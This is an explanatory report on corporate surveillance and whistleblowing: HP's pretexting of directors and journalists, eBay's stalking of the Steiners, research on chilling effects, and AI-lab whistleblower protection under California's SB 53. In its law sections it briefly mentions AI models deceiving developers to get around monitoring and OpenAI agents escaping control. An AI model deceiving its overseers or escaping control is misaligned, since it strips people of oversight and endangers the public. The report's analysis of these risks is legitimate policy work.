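Hewlett-Packard (HP), the computer maker, also hired contractors to find the source of a leak, but its own lawyers supervised the search. In 2005 and 2006, people working for HP tricked telephone companies into handing over the call records of its directors and of journalists who covered it. In 2019, members of eBay's security staff stalked a married couple in Massachusetts because their writing about the company had annoyed its executives, not because of a leak.

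### The leak from HP's board

HP's directors had good reason to worry, because someone was telling reporters about their confidential discussions. The fullest account is the record of a House Committee on Energy and Commerce hearing, *Hewlett-Packard's Pretexting Scandal* (2006). Early in 2005 HP's chief executive had the company's outside lawyer, Larry Sonsini, ask every director about the leaks, and nobody confessed. The board never voted on how to respond, but Patricia Dunn, who became its non-executive chairman that February, testified that seven of the nine directors then asked her individually to deal with the problem.

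Dunn went to the finance chief, who sent her to the head of security. The head of security sent her to Ronald DeLia, a private investigator in Boston. DeLia bought telephone records from a firm called Action Research Group, which bought them from subcontractors. The subcontractors got the records by pretexting, or pretending to be someone else to obtain that person's private information.

DeLia's search ended in August 2005 without finding the source. After the news site CNET published details of a board meeting in January 2006, HP began another search, this time involving its own staff. The investigators eventually targeted nine journalists, seven current or former directors, two employees and some of their relatives. Dunn testified that they had obtained her records too.

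The investigators also followed people, and they emailed the CNET reporter Dawn Kawamoto as "Jacob", an unhappy HP employee they had invented. Its attachment was supposed to notify them when someone opened it and show roughly where that person was. They hoped Kawamoto would forward the email to George Keyworth, the director they suspected, but the trick failed. A briefing prepared for Dunn in February 2006 listed studies of placing undercover clerical workers in the San Francisco offices of CNET and the Wall Street Journal. Dunn said she did not believe she had seen that page.

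### What HP's lawyers were asked

HP's general counsel, Ann Baskins, knew about the method by June 2005, when her handwritten notes described calling phone companies and using a "pretext to extract info". Dunn testified that she had not understood until mid-2006 that anyone was using false identities, and that she had repeatedly asked for assurances that everything was legal. DeLia had told Sonsini's law firm that he had no doubt he explained the technique to Dunn. He refused to testify, so the committee could not question him about the contradiction.

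For the 2006 search, Dunn suggested hiring an outside firm. By her account, Baskins insisted on Kevin Hunsaker, a lawyer who reported to Baskins and handled HP's ethics investigations. Joe Barton, who chaired the full committee, understood that Hunsaker ran the search so that attorney-client privilege would keep it confidential. Running the search made Hunsaker responsible for getting results from the same methods he should have reviewed as a lawyer.

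On 30 January 2006 Hunsaker asked HP's investigations manager, Anthony Gentilucci, how DeLia obtained the records. Gentilucci said that investigators called telephone operators "under some ruse" and that he thought this was "on the edge but above board". Hunsaker replied, "I shouldn't have asked."

HP's security staff gave better advice than its lawyers. Two days before that exchange, Hunsaker had asked Fred Adler, a former law enforcement officer on HP's computer security team, whether there was a lawful way to get a director's text messages. Adler replied within minutes that it would require the consent of the customer or whoever paid the bill. On 7 February Vince Nye, who worked for Gentilucci, wrote to him that collecting phone records was "unethical at the least, and probably illegal" and asked him to stop it immediately.

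Adler and a colleague also complained to their managers, who took the matter to HP's lawyers and were told that at least two attorneys had approved the methods. Adler testified that one of them was Hunsaker and that he didn't know the name of the other. According to Ed Whitfield, who chaired the hearing, the only formal legal opinion the committee found came from DeLia's own lawyer, and a law clerk had written it. Dunn mentioned another memo, which she said HP had not produced.

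Sonsini could have been an independent check, but he relied on others' assurances and passed them on. He received a report on the investigation in April 2006, noticed a footnote that described the method of obtaining phone records as lawful, and asked Baskins about it. She assured him that HP had taken legal advice. In June he told a director who had resigned in May that the process was "well done and within legal limits". He later testified that he was passing on what HP's legal department had told him and had not known what pretexting was.

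Legal review should therefore have stopped HP. Nye's email was reason enough to pause the search in February 2006 and show the method to an uninvolved lawyer. Dunn's idea of hiring an outside firm might not have helped, because DeLia was also an outsider and his lawyer's opinion was worth very little.

Mark Hurd, the chief executive, approved the wording of the "Jacob" email, though he said he did not remember hearing about the tracking device. In March he received a report that described the pretexting and did not read it. He told the committee that this was "not my finest hour", and that the chief executive of a company with 151,000 employees could not be "the backstop for every process". That is reasonable for most processes, but less so for a secret investigation of the board that employed him.

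The chairman had requested the operation, the general counsel had overseen it and the company's ethics lawyer had run it, so Hurd's description of it as a "rogue investigation" doesn't fit.

### The consequences for HP

On 18 May 2006 the board learned that Keyworth was the source of the January article and voted to ask him to resign, but he refused at the time. A congresswoman at the hearing said he had reportedly told his colleagues that he would have explained everything if they had asked him.

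Another director, Thomas Perkins, resigned at that meeting. *In the Matter of Hewlett-Packard Company* (2007), an order by the SEC, the US financial markets regulator, says he objected to naming Keyworth before the full board and to asking him to leave. Perkins did not object to the use of phone records until later. HP told investors that he had resigned but not why, and disclosed more only in September, after he and SEC staff had begun asking questions. The SEC ordered HP not to break disclosure rules again. HP neither admitted nor denied the findings.

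Dunn left the board on 22 September 2006. Baskins resigned on the morning of the hearing, 28 September, and was one of ten witnesses who refused to answer questions because their answers might incriminate them. Hunsaker and Gentilucci had also left the company by then.

In October, California's Attorney General charged Dunn, Hunsaker, DeLia and two people who had supplied the records, as the journalist Duncan Martell reported. The case was weaker than the public anger suggested. Fortune (2006) pointed out that lawyers had repeatedly assured Dunn the methods were legal, and that one of the charges relied on a 1982 law that had apparently never been used against pretexting. A judge dismissed the charges against Dunn in March 2007, and several other defendants also had charges dropped that year.

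HP paid $14.5 million to settle California's civil claims, with no finding of liability. Datamation reported that $13.5 million of it went to a fund for investigating violations of privacy and intellectual property rights. According to CRN's *HP Settles California 'Pretexting' Charges, Pays $14.5 Million*, HP also agreed to five years of new controls and gave its chief ethics officer the job of checking that investigations respected privacy.

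Appointing Jon Hoak as the new ethics chief was a weak safeguard because he reported to Hurd, who had approved the fake email, and had been general counsel at Hurd's previous company. Congress addressed the legal uncertainty more directly with a federal law that took effect in January 2007 and made obtaining phone records by pretexting a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison.

### From irritation to a security operation at eBay

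Ina and David Steiner published EcommerceBytes, a website and newsletter for people who sell goods online, from their home in Natick, Massachusetts. eBay's leaders disliked the site's articles and the reader comments beneath them.

IBTimes UK's *Former eBay Inc. Employees Settle After Allegedly Terrorizing Massachusetts Couple* quotes eBay executives' messages from the court papers. In April 2019 the chief executive, Devin Wenig, shared a link to an article about his pay. The communications chief, Steve Wymer, replied, "We are going to crush this lady." The next month Wenig texted, "Take her down."

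Wymer later wrote "I want to see ashes" to Jim Baugh, who ran eBay's security department, and told him to do whatever was necessary and take as long as he needed. The Steiners alleged in their lawsuit that Wymer also promised to "embrace managing any bad fallout". In these messages, Wymer did not accuse the Steiners of threatening anyone or stealing anything.

Baugh's team began its campaign on about 5 August 2019. It sent the Steiners live insects, a funeral wreath, a bloody pig mask and a book on surviving the death of a spouse. It also posted advertisements inviting strangers to the couple's home for sex, and threatened on Twitter to visit them. Members of the team then flew to Massachusetts to follow the couple and put a GPS tracker on their car. eBay later admitted these details, according to *eBay Inc. to Pay $3 Million in Connection with Corporate Cyberstalking Campaign*, from the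 U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts.

According to the criminal complaint prosecutors filed in 2020, the team also planned to have an eBay security manager, a former police officer, contact the Steiners and offer to help stop the harassment that his own colleagues were carrying out. The team hoped this would earn eBay friendlier coverage and help it identify an anonymous critic who had been commenting on the site.

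The Steiners noticed the people following them and called the police, who traced a rental car to a team member and contacted eBay. The team offered to help the police while lying to them and to eBay's own lawyers, then deleted messages and falsified records.

Prosecutors said that Baugh and a colleague, in case the police stopped them in Natick, had carried false documents describing the Steiners as "persons of interest" who had threatened eBay's executives. Security departments have good reasons to keep person-of-interest files, and Anthropic has its own person-of-interest process, but Baugh's team used the label to disguise a campaign against two journalists.

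### Where a check could have stopped eBay

eBay should have rejected the operation because of its purpose, before anyone went to Natick. Wymer could have asked for a correction, answered the articles or consulted a libel lawyer. A request to the security department should have required some evidence of danger, and there was none. If Baugh had been required to state in writing what threat the Steiners posed before his staff could spend money on them, he would have had to refuse the request or lie.

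The reporting line made a refusal unlikely, because the executives who felt insulted could text the head of security directly and he had no obvious person to ask whether their request was proper. Wenig's lawyers said that people had misunderstood his message and that he meant only lawful action, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Wenig denied knowing of the campaign, and prosecutors never charged him. He may be telling the truth, but it is still dangerous to write "take her down" when the message can reach a department with investigators, a travel budget and experience of following people.

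Better records might have exposed the operation sooner but probably would not have prevented it. HP's staff wrote down nearly everything, so Congress could reconstruct their decisions precisely, but the chief executive didn't read the report. At eBay, Baugh's security team controlled its own records and destroyed some of them. An independent office that received the team's travel bookings and purchase orders could have questioned its purchase of a funeral wreath.

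### Sentences, penalty and settlement

Seven former eBay employees and contractors pleaded guilty:

| Person | Job | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Jim Baugh | Senior director of safety and security | 57 months in prison |
| David Harville | Director of global resiliency | 24 months in prison |
| Philip Cooke | Senior manager of security operations | 18 months in prison and 12 months of home confinement |
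| Stephanie Popp | Senior manager of global intelligence | 12 months in prison |
| Stephanie Stockwell | Manager of global intelligence | One year of home confinement |
| Veronica Zea | Contract intelligence analyst | One year of home confinement |
| Brian Gilbert | Senior manager of security operations | Awaiting sentence in January 2024 |

In January 2024 prosecutors charged eBay itself with four counts of stalking, one of witness tampering and one of obstructing justice. eBay admitted the facts and paid $3 million under a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets a company avoid trial if it meets certain conditions. It also had to improve its compliance programme and accept an independent monitor for three years. The $3 million was the legal maximum for the six offences, but eBay takes in about that much revenue in under three hours.

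The Steiners' civil suit, which they filed in Boston in 2021, cost eBay far more. The two sides announced a settlement in February 2026, but it fell through. In June the couple asked the judge to reopen the case, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker. They reached a final settlement of $55.7 million on 27 July.

The Steiners receive $48.7 million of the $55.7 million settlement. eBay pays them $46.15 million, Wenig $2 million, the former operations chief Wendy Jones $500,000 and Wymer $50,000 (Morton, *eBay, Former Executives Settle Cyberstalking Case for $55.7 Million*). The other $7 million goes to charities, including $1 million from Wenig to one that defends free speech.

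The agreement has no confidentiality clause, so the couple can talk about what happened, according to Retail Insight Network. As a condition of the settlement, eBay published a statement condemning the employees who pleaded guilty and acknowledging the "unprofessional tone" of messages by Wenig, Wymer and Jones. That phrase understates messages such as "I want to see ashes". Because the case ended without a trial, no jury decided what the three executives knew or intended.

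### How far AI labs resemble HP and eBay

Nobody has alleged that an AI lab impersonated a journalist, stalked a critic or destroyed evidence. OpenAI reportedly asked its researchers to unlock their phones when it wanted to see their Signal chats, so they knew about the search and could object, while HP's directors learned about the company's search months later.

HP's search is the closer comparison to OpenAI's because both began with a real leak of company secrets to the press, OpenAI's in September 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have said who approved the phone checks, or whether any lawyer outside the investigation reviewed them. A good review may have taken place, but HP's staff heard that lawyers had approved everything, so OpenAI's employees would have reason to ask which lawyers approved the checks and what those lawyers had been told.

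The resemblance to eBay is weaker, but it concerns the people outside a lab who are easiest to hurt. Small nonprofits and newsletter writers criticise AI executives by name, sometimes harshly, and executives can take that as personally as Wenig took an article about his pay. The labs also face real violence, whereas the Steiners were not violent and Baugh's team had to invent a threat. After the attacks of April 2026, a security manager who wanted to investigate an irritating critic could more easily find a plausible reason, and an honest manager could more easily mistake an irritating critic for a dangerous one.

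AI labs already hold the kind of private information that HP's investigators had to obtain by fraud. Millions of people, including journalists and employees with doubts about their work, type private matters into ChatGPT and Claude. There are no reports of a lab searching these conversations to find a reporter's source. The 2007 law would not prevent such a search, because it punishes people who trick telephone companies, and a lab would be searching its own records.

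## What studies have measured about surveillance, secrecy and speaking up

The HP and eBay cases became public because someone caught the companies, and they don't show how many people elsewhere keep quiet for fear of similar treatment. Economists and legal scholars have tried to measure this by comparing what large groups of people did before and after a sudden change in how much they had to fear. Their results suggest that the deterrent effect is real but usually modest. Nobody appears to have measured it at an AI lab.

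### Reading and searching after June 2013

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the US National Security Agency was collecting internet users' data on a huge scale. Millions of people learned within a few weeks that the government might be watching them, so researchers could compare how people behaved before and after.

Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, added up the monthly views of 48 English Wikipedia articles from January 2012 to August 2014. The articles matched terrorism keywords that US officials use to monitor social media, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". He fitted one trend line to the months before the Snowden revelations and another to the months after, then measured the gap between the lines and the change in their slope.

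Views fell immediately by about 30%. The article on Hamas distorted the figures because it drew very heavy traffic during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. Without it, the drop was just under 25%, and the trend went from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000. All of English Wikipedia lost around 15% of its traffic in the same month, so surveillance could explain only about 10 percentage points of the drop. Articles on security agencies, infrastructure and popular subjects showed no statistically significant change.

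Penney's evidence for a lasting effect is weaker than his evidence for a sudden one, because the trend reversed only after he removed the Hamas article. He also had no comparison group of readers whom the revelations could not have affected. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised interest in terrorism shortly before the revelations, which would make the fall in June look larger. When Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each topic if they knew the government was monitoring them, the average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint, which fits a small effect better than a large one.

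The earlier *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2014) covered 282 Google search terms in eleven countries. The researchers had people rate how sensitive each term was. American searches for terms that raters thought could get them into trouble with the government fell by about 5%. In Lawfare's *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*, Tucker added that people in other countries also searched less for personally sensitive terms such as "eating disorder".

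Penney lists several weaknesses in the search data. Google publishes a relative index, not the number of searches, the data stopped in December 2013, and some people may have switched to another search engine. Headlines claimed that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, which StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014) called "a wild exaggeration" of a small but definite change.

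Other studies found smaller or briefer effects. According to Penney, Sören Preibusch studied Bing searches and the use of Tor, a browser that hides its users' identity, and found that people changed their behaviour immediately but soon went back to their old habits. In a 2013 experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, the risk of having embarrassing behaviour exposed online had little effect on what people did, although those who worry about exposure may have avoided the risk from the start. In a 2015 Pew Research Center survey, only 22% of American adults said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat" since the Snowden revelations.

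### Secrecy agreements and what workers publish

Sockin, Sojourner and Starr (2022), in *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, studied three state laws that stopped employers from using secrecy agreements to hide unlawful conduct. The laws also covered promises not to criticise the company. California's and New Jersey's laws took effect in 2019 and Illinois's in 2020. The researchers used about 3.65 million reviews from Glassdoor, a website where workers rate their employers from one to five stars.

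The three states had passed other laws against harassment at about the same time, so simply comparing them with other states would have been misleading. The researchers therefore combined three comparisons: before and after each law, between states with and without one, and between industries where secrecy agreements are common and those where they are rarer. If the agreements had been keeping people quiet, ratings should have fallen most in the industries that used them most.

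Ratings did fall. The estimate implies a drop of 0.27 stars in an industry where every worker had signed. In an average industry, where about 60% had signed, the drop was about 0.16 stars, or 4.7% of the average rating of 3.48. Mentions of harassment or bullying rose by 22%, from a low base of about 1.9% of reviews. Reviewers were also about 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests that they had become less afraid of their employers identifying them. Complaints to the federal agencies for workplace safety and discrimination rose as well.

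Sockin and colleagues published a revised version in the journal PNAS in 2026. Its estimates are slightly larger, with ratings falling about 6% and mentions of harassment rising 24%, according to the Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026).

The laws may not account for the whole effect. News coverage of secrecy agreements peaked around the time the states passed the laws, and the researchers attributed 20 to 30% of the changes in ratings and concealment to this publicity. They also measured the effect over only a couple of years. Glassdoor reviews are anonymous, so the effect on people who must give their names could be quite different.

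Journalists also seem to benefit when states weaken non-disclosure agreements. *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Holstead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) compared companies in states that had done so with companies elsewhere. News coverage of the affected companies increased and became more negative, especially on legal issues and corporate responsibility. The increase was concentrated among large employers that the press already followed closely.

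Studies of how employers reacted to limits on secrecy agreements have found mixed results. An early draft by deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, reports that workplace safety and other conditions improved after states introduced such limits, and that companies filled vacancies faster. But *Anti-Harassment Policy and the Startup Labor Market*, which used LinkedIn data on more than 50,000 American startups with venture capital funding, found that similar reforms cut their hiring of women by about 8%. The drop was concentrated among junior women and in small or male-dominated startups. Some founders apparently responded to the loss of secrecy by not hiring the people they thought most likely to have something to report. A lab could likewise reject applicants with a record of raising safety concerns, and those applicants would find it very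 hard to prove why.

### The cost of losing a job

Dismissal is one of the most expensive forms of retaliation for workers, and unemployment benefits reduce their financial loss. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that when unemployment benefits rose sharply in the United States, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator, and the regulator identified more violations and imposed more penalties. The increase in violations suggests that most of the additional complaints were not frivolous.

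Other things, such as the local job market, may change when benefits rise. But the effect was concentrated in companies with weak employee relations and poor internal controls, where retaliation was more likely. This pattern supports the researchers' explanation.

Workers also need to know that someone will act on a complaint. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, write that employees often don't know about regulators' whistleblowing programmes, doubt that a regulator will investigate, or fear retaliation. Regulators increasingly try to reach them with press releases that describe how whistleblowers contributed to enforcement actions.

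Money can also encourage people to report. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a law that lets whistleblowers sue companies for defrauding the US government and keep a share of any money recovered. After appeals court decisions increased the financial incentive, whistleblowers filed more lawsuits and the government joined a larger percentage of them, which suggests the additional cases were not mostly weak. Someone who reports that a lab skipped a safety test would usually get no such reward.

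Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers in many industries, none of them from today's frontier labs. Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers had suffered retaliation, and between 43% and 57% had suffered career damage. The ranges allow for cases where the facts are unknown. These rates are probably too high for whistleblowers in general, because people usually become famous whistleblowers after something dramatic happens to them. Only 13% had sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute to the same selection bias.

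### What is known about AI workers

Most of the evidence on AI workers comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin nonprofit that supports insiders and campaigns for their protection. Its *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* reports from interviews that many current and former lab employees did not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences" from using it, and thought dismissal less likely. Most of the staff AIWI surveyed at frontier developers did not know whether their company had a whistleblowing policy, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*.

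These findings are plausible, but people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may be more worried than their colleagues. When AIWI published its call in 2025, none of the major AI companies released figures on how many reports they received or what came of them, so outsiders could not check them. The Information reported that one company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

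A newer survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, is open to staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It covers what concerns they know of and what stops people from raising them. Because the survey is anonymous, AIWI tries to screen out impostors with questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI plans to publish a report. Taking part is voluntary, so the results may miss the most frightened staff, who may not trust even an anonymous form.

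AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists sixteen disclosures about AI safety between March 2025 and February 2026, from a selection of 30 anonymous cases. In one, eight people told the Financial Times that OpenAI had cut safety testing of its flagship models from months to days. In another, an anonymous Meta employee was the source for a report that company policy let chatbots have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta then revised the policy. More than 30 current and former xAI workers described users' requests for child sexual abuse material.

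OpenAI's security team reportedly built a special version of ChatGPT to find leakers. It could read internal messages, emails and documents. Staff gave it news articles, and it identified which employees had access to the leaked information. Employees who know about this tool have good reason to think anonymity protects them less than it used to, though no one has measured whether fewer people now talk to reporters.

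Three of the sixteen cases did not come mainly from lab staff. Their sources were nonprofit leaders whom OpenAI had subpoenaed, a former Pentagon official, and people familiar with the use of xAI's chatbot Grok to monitor federal workers. Another case concerned slow progress on building data centres, which has little to do with safety. The list's entries include seven cases about OpenAI and six about xAI, but AIWI's announcement gives six and five. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies for their side.

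AIWI concludes that anonymous disclosure now far outpaces named disclosure, because it found only six named cases over nearly a decade. The comparison is shaky because reporters have always relied on unnamed sources, and they write much more about AI companies than they did in 2018. The number of anonymous stories could therefore rise even if insiders had become no more willing to talk.

### Why a count cannot measure silence

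Estimating how many people a lab has silenced requires knowing how many saw something worth reporting. Sixteen disclosures could come from 20 worried groups of employees, most of which spoke up, or from 2,000, almost all of which kept quiet. A rise in disclosures would be as ambiguous as Millstone's 42 allegations a year, since either the danger could have grown or staff could have become more willing to speak up.

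Beri and Baker point out that their sample contains only people whose reports succeeded, so they cannot say why some people speak up and others stay silent. They tried to compensate by noting what was known about colleagues who had the same information and did not report it, but they found too little to publish.

Official inspection records miss many violations of labour law because the affected workers never complain. In *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints*, Weil, Costa and Schneider (2026) therefore surveyed retail and food service workers about both the violations they had experienced and the complaints they had made. A similar survey of lab staff would ask whether they had seen a serious risk in the past year, and then whether they had told anyone. The first question would show how many staff had seen a risk, including those who never reported it, which a list of disclosures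 cannot show.

### Which findings apply to frontier labs

The research on secrecy agreements probably applies best to AI labs. These agreements covered 70% of workers in professional and technical services, the highest share of any industry, and 65% in the information industry, so the measured effects come partly from industries like AI. But the three state laws protected people who disclosed unlawful conduct, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. California's law had already been in force for more than five years when OpenAI's exit agreements became public.

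The result on unemployment benefits applies in principle to AI labs, but a few hundred dollars a week would hardly influence a researcher who can find another well-paid job within a month. Losing unvested equity or a visa may matter more to her, and no one has measured how these losses affect reporting. The original finding may apply almost unchanged to a contractor who labels data for a chatbot.

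The Wikipedia and Google studies are the hardest to apply to AI labs. They measured how people reacted to a distant government that was very unlikely to take an interest in them individually, and people who avoided an article lost little. A lab's security team knows its staff by name and can dismiss them, so the fear should be stronger. But a researcher who believes that a model could kill people has a much stronger reason to speak up than a curious reader has to look up dirty bombs.

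Labs also have too few staff to detect effects of the size these studies found. If a lab's employees normally report ten serious concerns a year and a new monitoring programme deterred a tenth of these reports, the lab would receive nine, and nobody could tell that drop from normal variation between years.

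## What whistleblower law protects at an AI lab

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act protects nuclear workers, and Congress has passed similar laws for railway and food workers, but none for people who build AI. A lab employee who finds a danger has to work out whether any of several overlapping laws protects her, which dangers she may report, and whom she may tell.

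Most frontier labs have their headquarters in California, so its laws matter most. The state's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal, state or local law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, added rules for AI developers that took effect at the start of 2026. Encode was campaigning for SB 53 when OpenAI demanded its messages.

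### Which workers the laws protect

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, changes or gains access to model weights without permission, and this causes death, injury or damage to property
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, results in actual harm
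- a developer loses control of a model, and someone dies or is injured
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

Nobody knows yet how many people this definition includes. It could cover a large share of a lab's staff, because anyone who works on information security is partly responsible for preventing the theft of weights, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. A court could also limit it to the safety team, or to the few team members who work on catastrophic risks. An engineer who notices a problem outside her own job would have to report it without knowing whether the definition covers her.

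Neither California law covers contractors, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have protected contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers, and the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* called that scope close to ideal. The final law doesn't protect outside evaluators such as METR either.

The Assembly amended the bill on 5 September 2025, according to a California Legislature analysis, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press article *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that several early supporters regretted the narrower protections. One was the Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers and had backed an early draft.

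The final law's lack of protection for contractors is a serious loss, but some other changes from the earlier draft helped whistleblowers. The final law lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. The draft banned company rules and policies that prevent reporting, and the final law also bans contracts that do so.

SB 53 applies only to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the Institute for Law & AI, OpenAI and xAI were the only companies publicly known to have done so as of January 2026. More companies have probably passed the threshold since then, because labs have released much more capable models. Employees of a lab below the threshold have to rely on the general statute.

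### What they may report

The general statute protects reports of illegal conduct, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers come from legal conduct. SB 53 partly fills this gap. A covered employee may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, even if the lab has broken no law. She needs reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, but does not have to be right.

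A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

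An employee can rarely make that calculation with confidence. A model that helps a criminal plan a huge cyberattack might not count, because a human directed it. Hundreds of deaths might not count either if they happened separately. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* gives the example of an employee who learns that a chatbot can contribute to psychotic episodes. That is a danger to public health, but it would probably not meet SB 53's definition. Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths.

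SB 53 covers foreseeable risks, so covered employees don't have to wait for a disaster to be protected. Winshell's report that insiders could lose protection because they caught a problem before it did any harm therefore goes too far. But SB 53 does not protect anyone else who reports a danger that breaks no law, no matter when they report it.

The general statute, section 1102.5, may be more useful at a lab than SB 53's own whistleblower section. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Breaking any of these duties violates state law, so any employee may report it under section 1102.5. If a lab skips a safety test that its framework promises, an employee can report that without having to estimate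 how many people the model might kill.

### Who may receive the report

An employee who reports a real danger to the wrong person can lose her protection. The laws differ in whom they allow her to tell:

| Law | Recipients | Journalists and nonprofits? |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute | Government and law enforcement agencies, managers, colleagues with power to investigate | No |
| SB 53 | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, covered colleagues with power to investigate | No |
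| Federal trade secret immunity | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence | No |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not yet law) | Congress, the Justice Department, the employer | No |
| EU whistleblower directive | The employer, public authorities | In some circumstances |

SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the term may not include members of Congress. An employee who warns a member of Congress about a danger that breaks no law might therefore have no claim.

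Reporting to the Attorney General has advantages. Bonta is already suing OpenAI over its agents' escapes, and an employee's report could give him information he has not obtained by subpoena. The state's public records law does not cover these reports, so journalists and rival labs cannot use it to get copies. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about the reports his office has reviewed. Those figures could be the first official count of warnings from inside AI labs, although they won't show how many employees said nothing.

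He may be able to do little about a danger that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that he has no clear mandate to intervene in such cases, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. An employee can therefore follow the rules and still reach an official who agrees with her but cannot act.

### The anonymous channel inside the lab

SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and the actions it has taken. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the employee has accused.

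Directors can therefore learn about a problem that managers would rather ignore. Two OpenAI employees warned executives about poor monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. If they had used this channel, the directors should have heard about the warning within three months, possibly before the breach.

The reporting channel's anonymity is less secure. SB 53 does not explicitly forbid a company from finding out who sent a report, and the sender may be easy to identify if only a few people knew the facts in it. OpenAI reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT to trace leaks. A company can also let its own lawyers run the channel, because the law requires only a "reasonable" process.

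Under SB 53, an employee may use the reporting channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the law bans retaliation against her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. If she sends an honest report based on weak evidence and the company identifies her, she may have no claim under SB 53.

### Contracts, trade secrets and the SEC

Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not use a contract or policy to stop a covered employee from making a protected report. So an agreement like the ones OpenAI gave departing staff until 2024 could no longer lawfully stop a safety researcher from making such a report to the Attorney General.

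SB 53 protects reports to the recipients it lists, which do not include newspapers. Its text therefore does not support the claim by two whistleblower lawyers, in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), that the law also forbids confidentiality agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

Federal securities law also limits confidentiality agreements. A 2011 SEC rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce such an agreement. The rule covers private companies. It would help an employee who believes a lab has lied to investors about its safety testing, but not one who thinks a model is dangerous and that investors know it.

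In 2024 lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's agreements broke this rule. AIWI writes that nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted. The SEC does reward people who report securities violations, and had paid them more than $2.2 billion by mid-2025, according to *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025).

An employee who hands over documents may also reveal trade secrets. Since 2016 the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given her immunity from civil and criminal liability if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". She can therefore show the documents to her own lawyer before deciding what to do. The immunity does not excuse unlawful access, such as breaking into a colleague's account to get the documents.

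SB 53 lets a covered employee tell the Attorney General about a danger that breaks no law, but the federal trade secret immunity applies only if she suspects a violation. If the lab sued her for disclosing trade secrets in such a report, she could argue that the lawsuit was retaliation. It would be safer for her report to identify a duty the lab may have broken, such as a promise in its safety framework.

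### After the lab retaliates

SB 53 lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order while her case continues, which could put her back in her job. She must show reasonable cause to believe the company broke the law. The judge must also consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, even if they have not sued. An appeal does not suspend the order. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

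If a whistleblower wins her case, the court can make the company pay her legal fees, but it is less clear whether SB 53 entitles her to compensation. Two lawyers writing for Bloomberg Government point out that, unlike other California whistleblower laws, SB 53 does not explicitly authorise it. The Institute for Law & AI thinks she could recover damages, and SB 53 preserves her remedies under other laws. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which would not deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue. A lab that breaks its own safety framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million.

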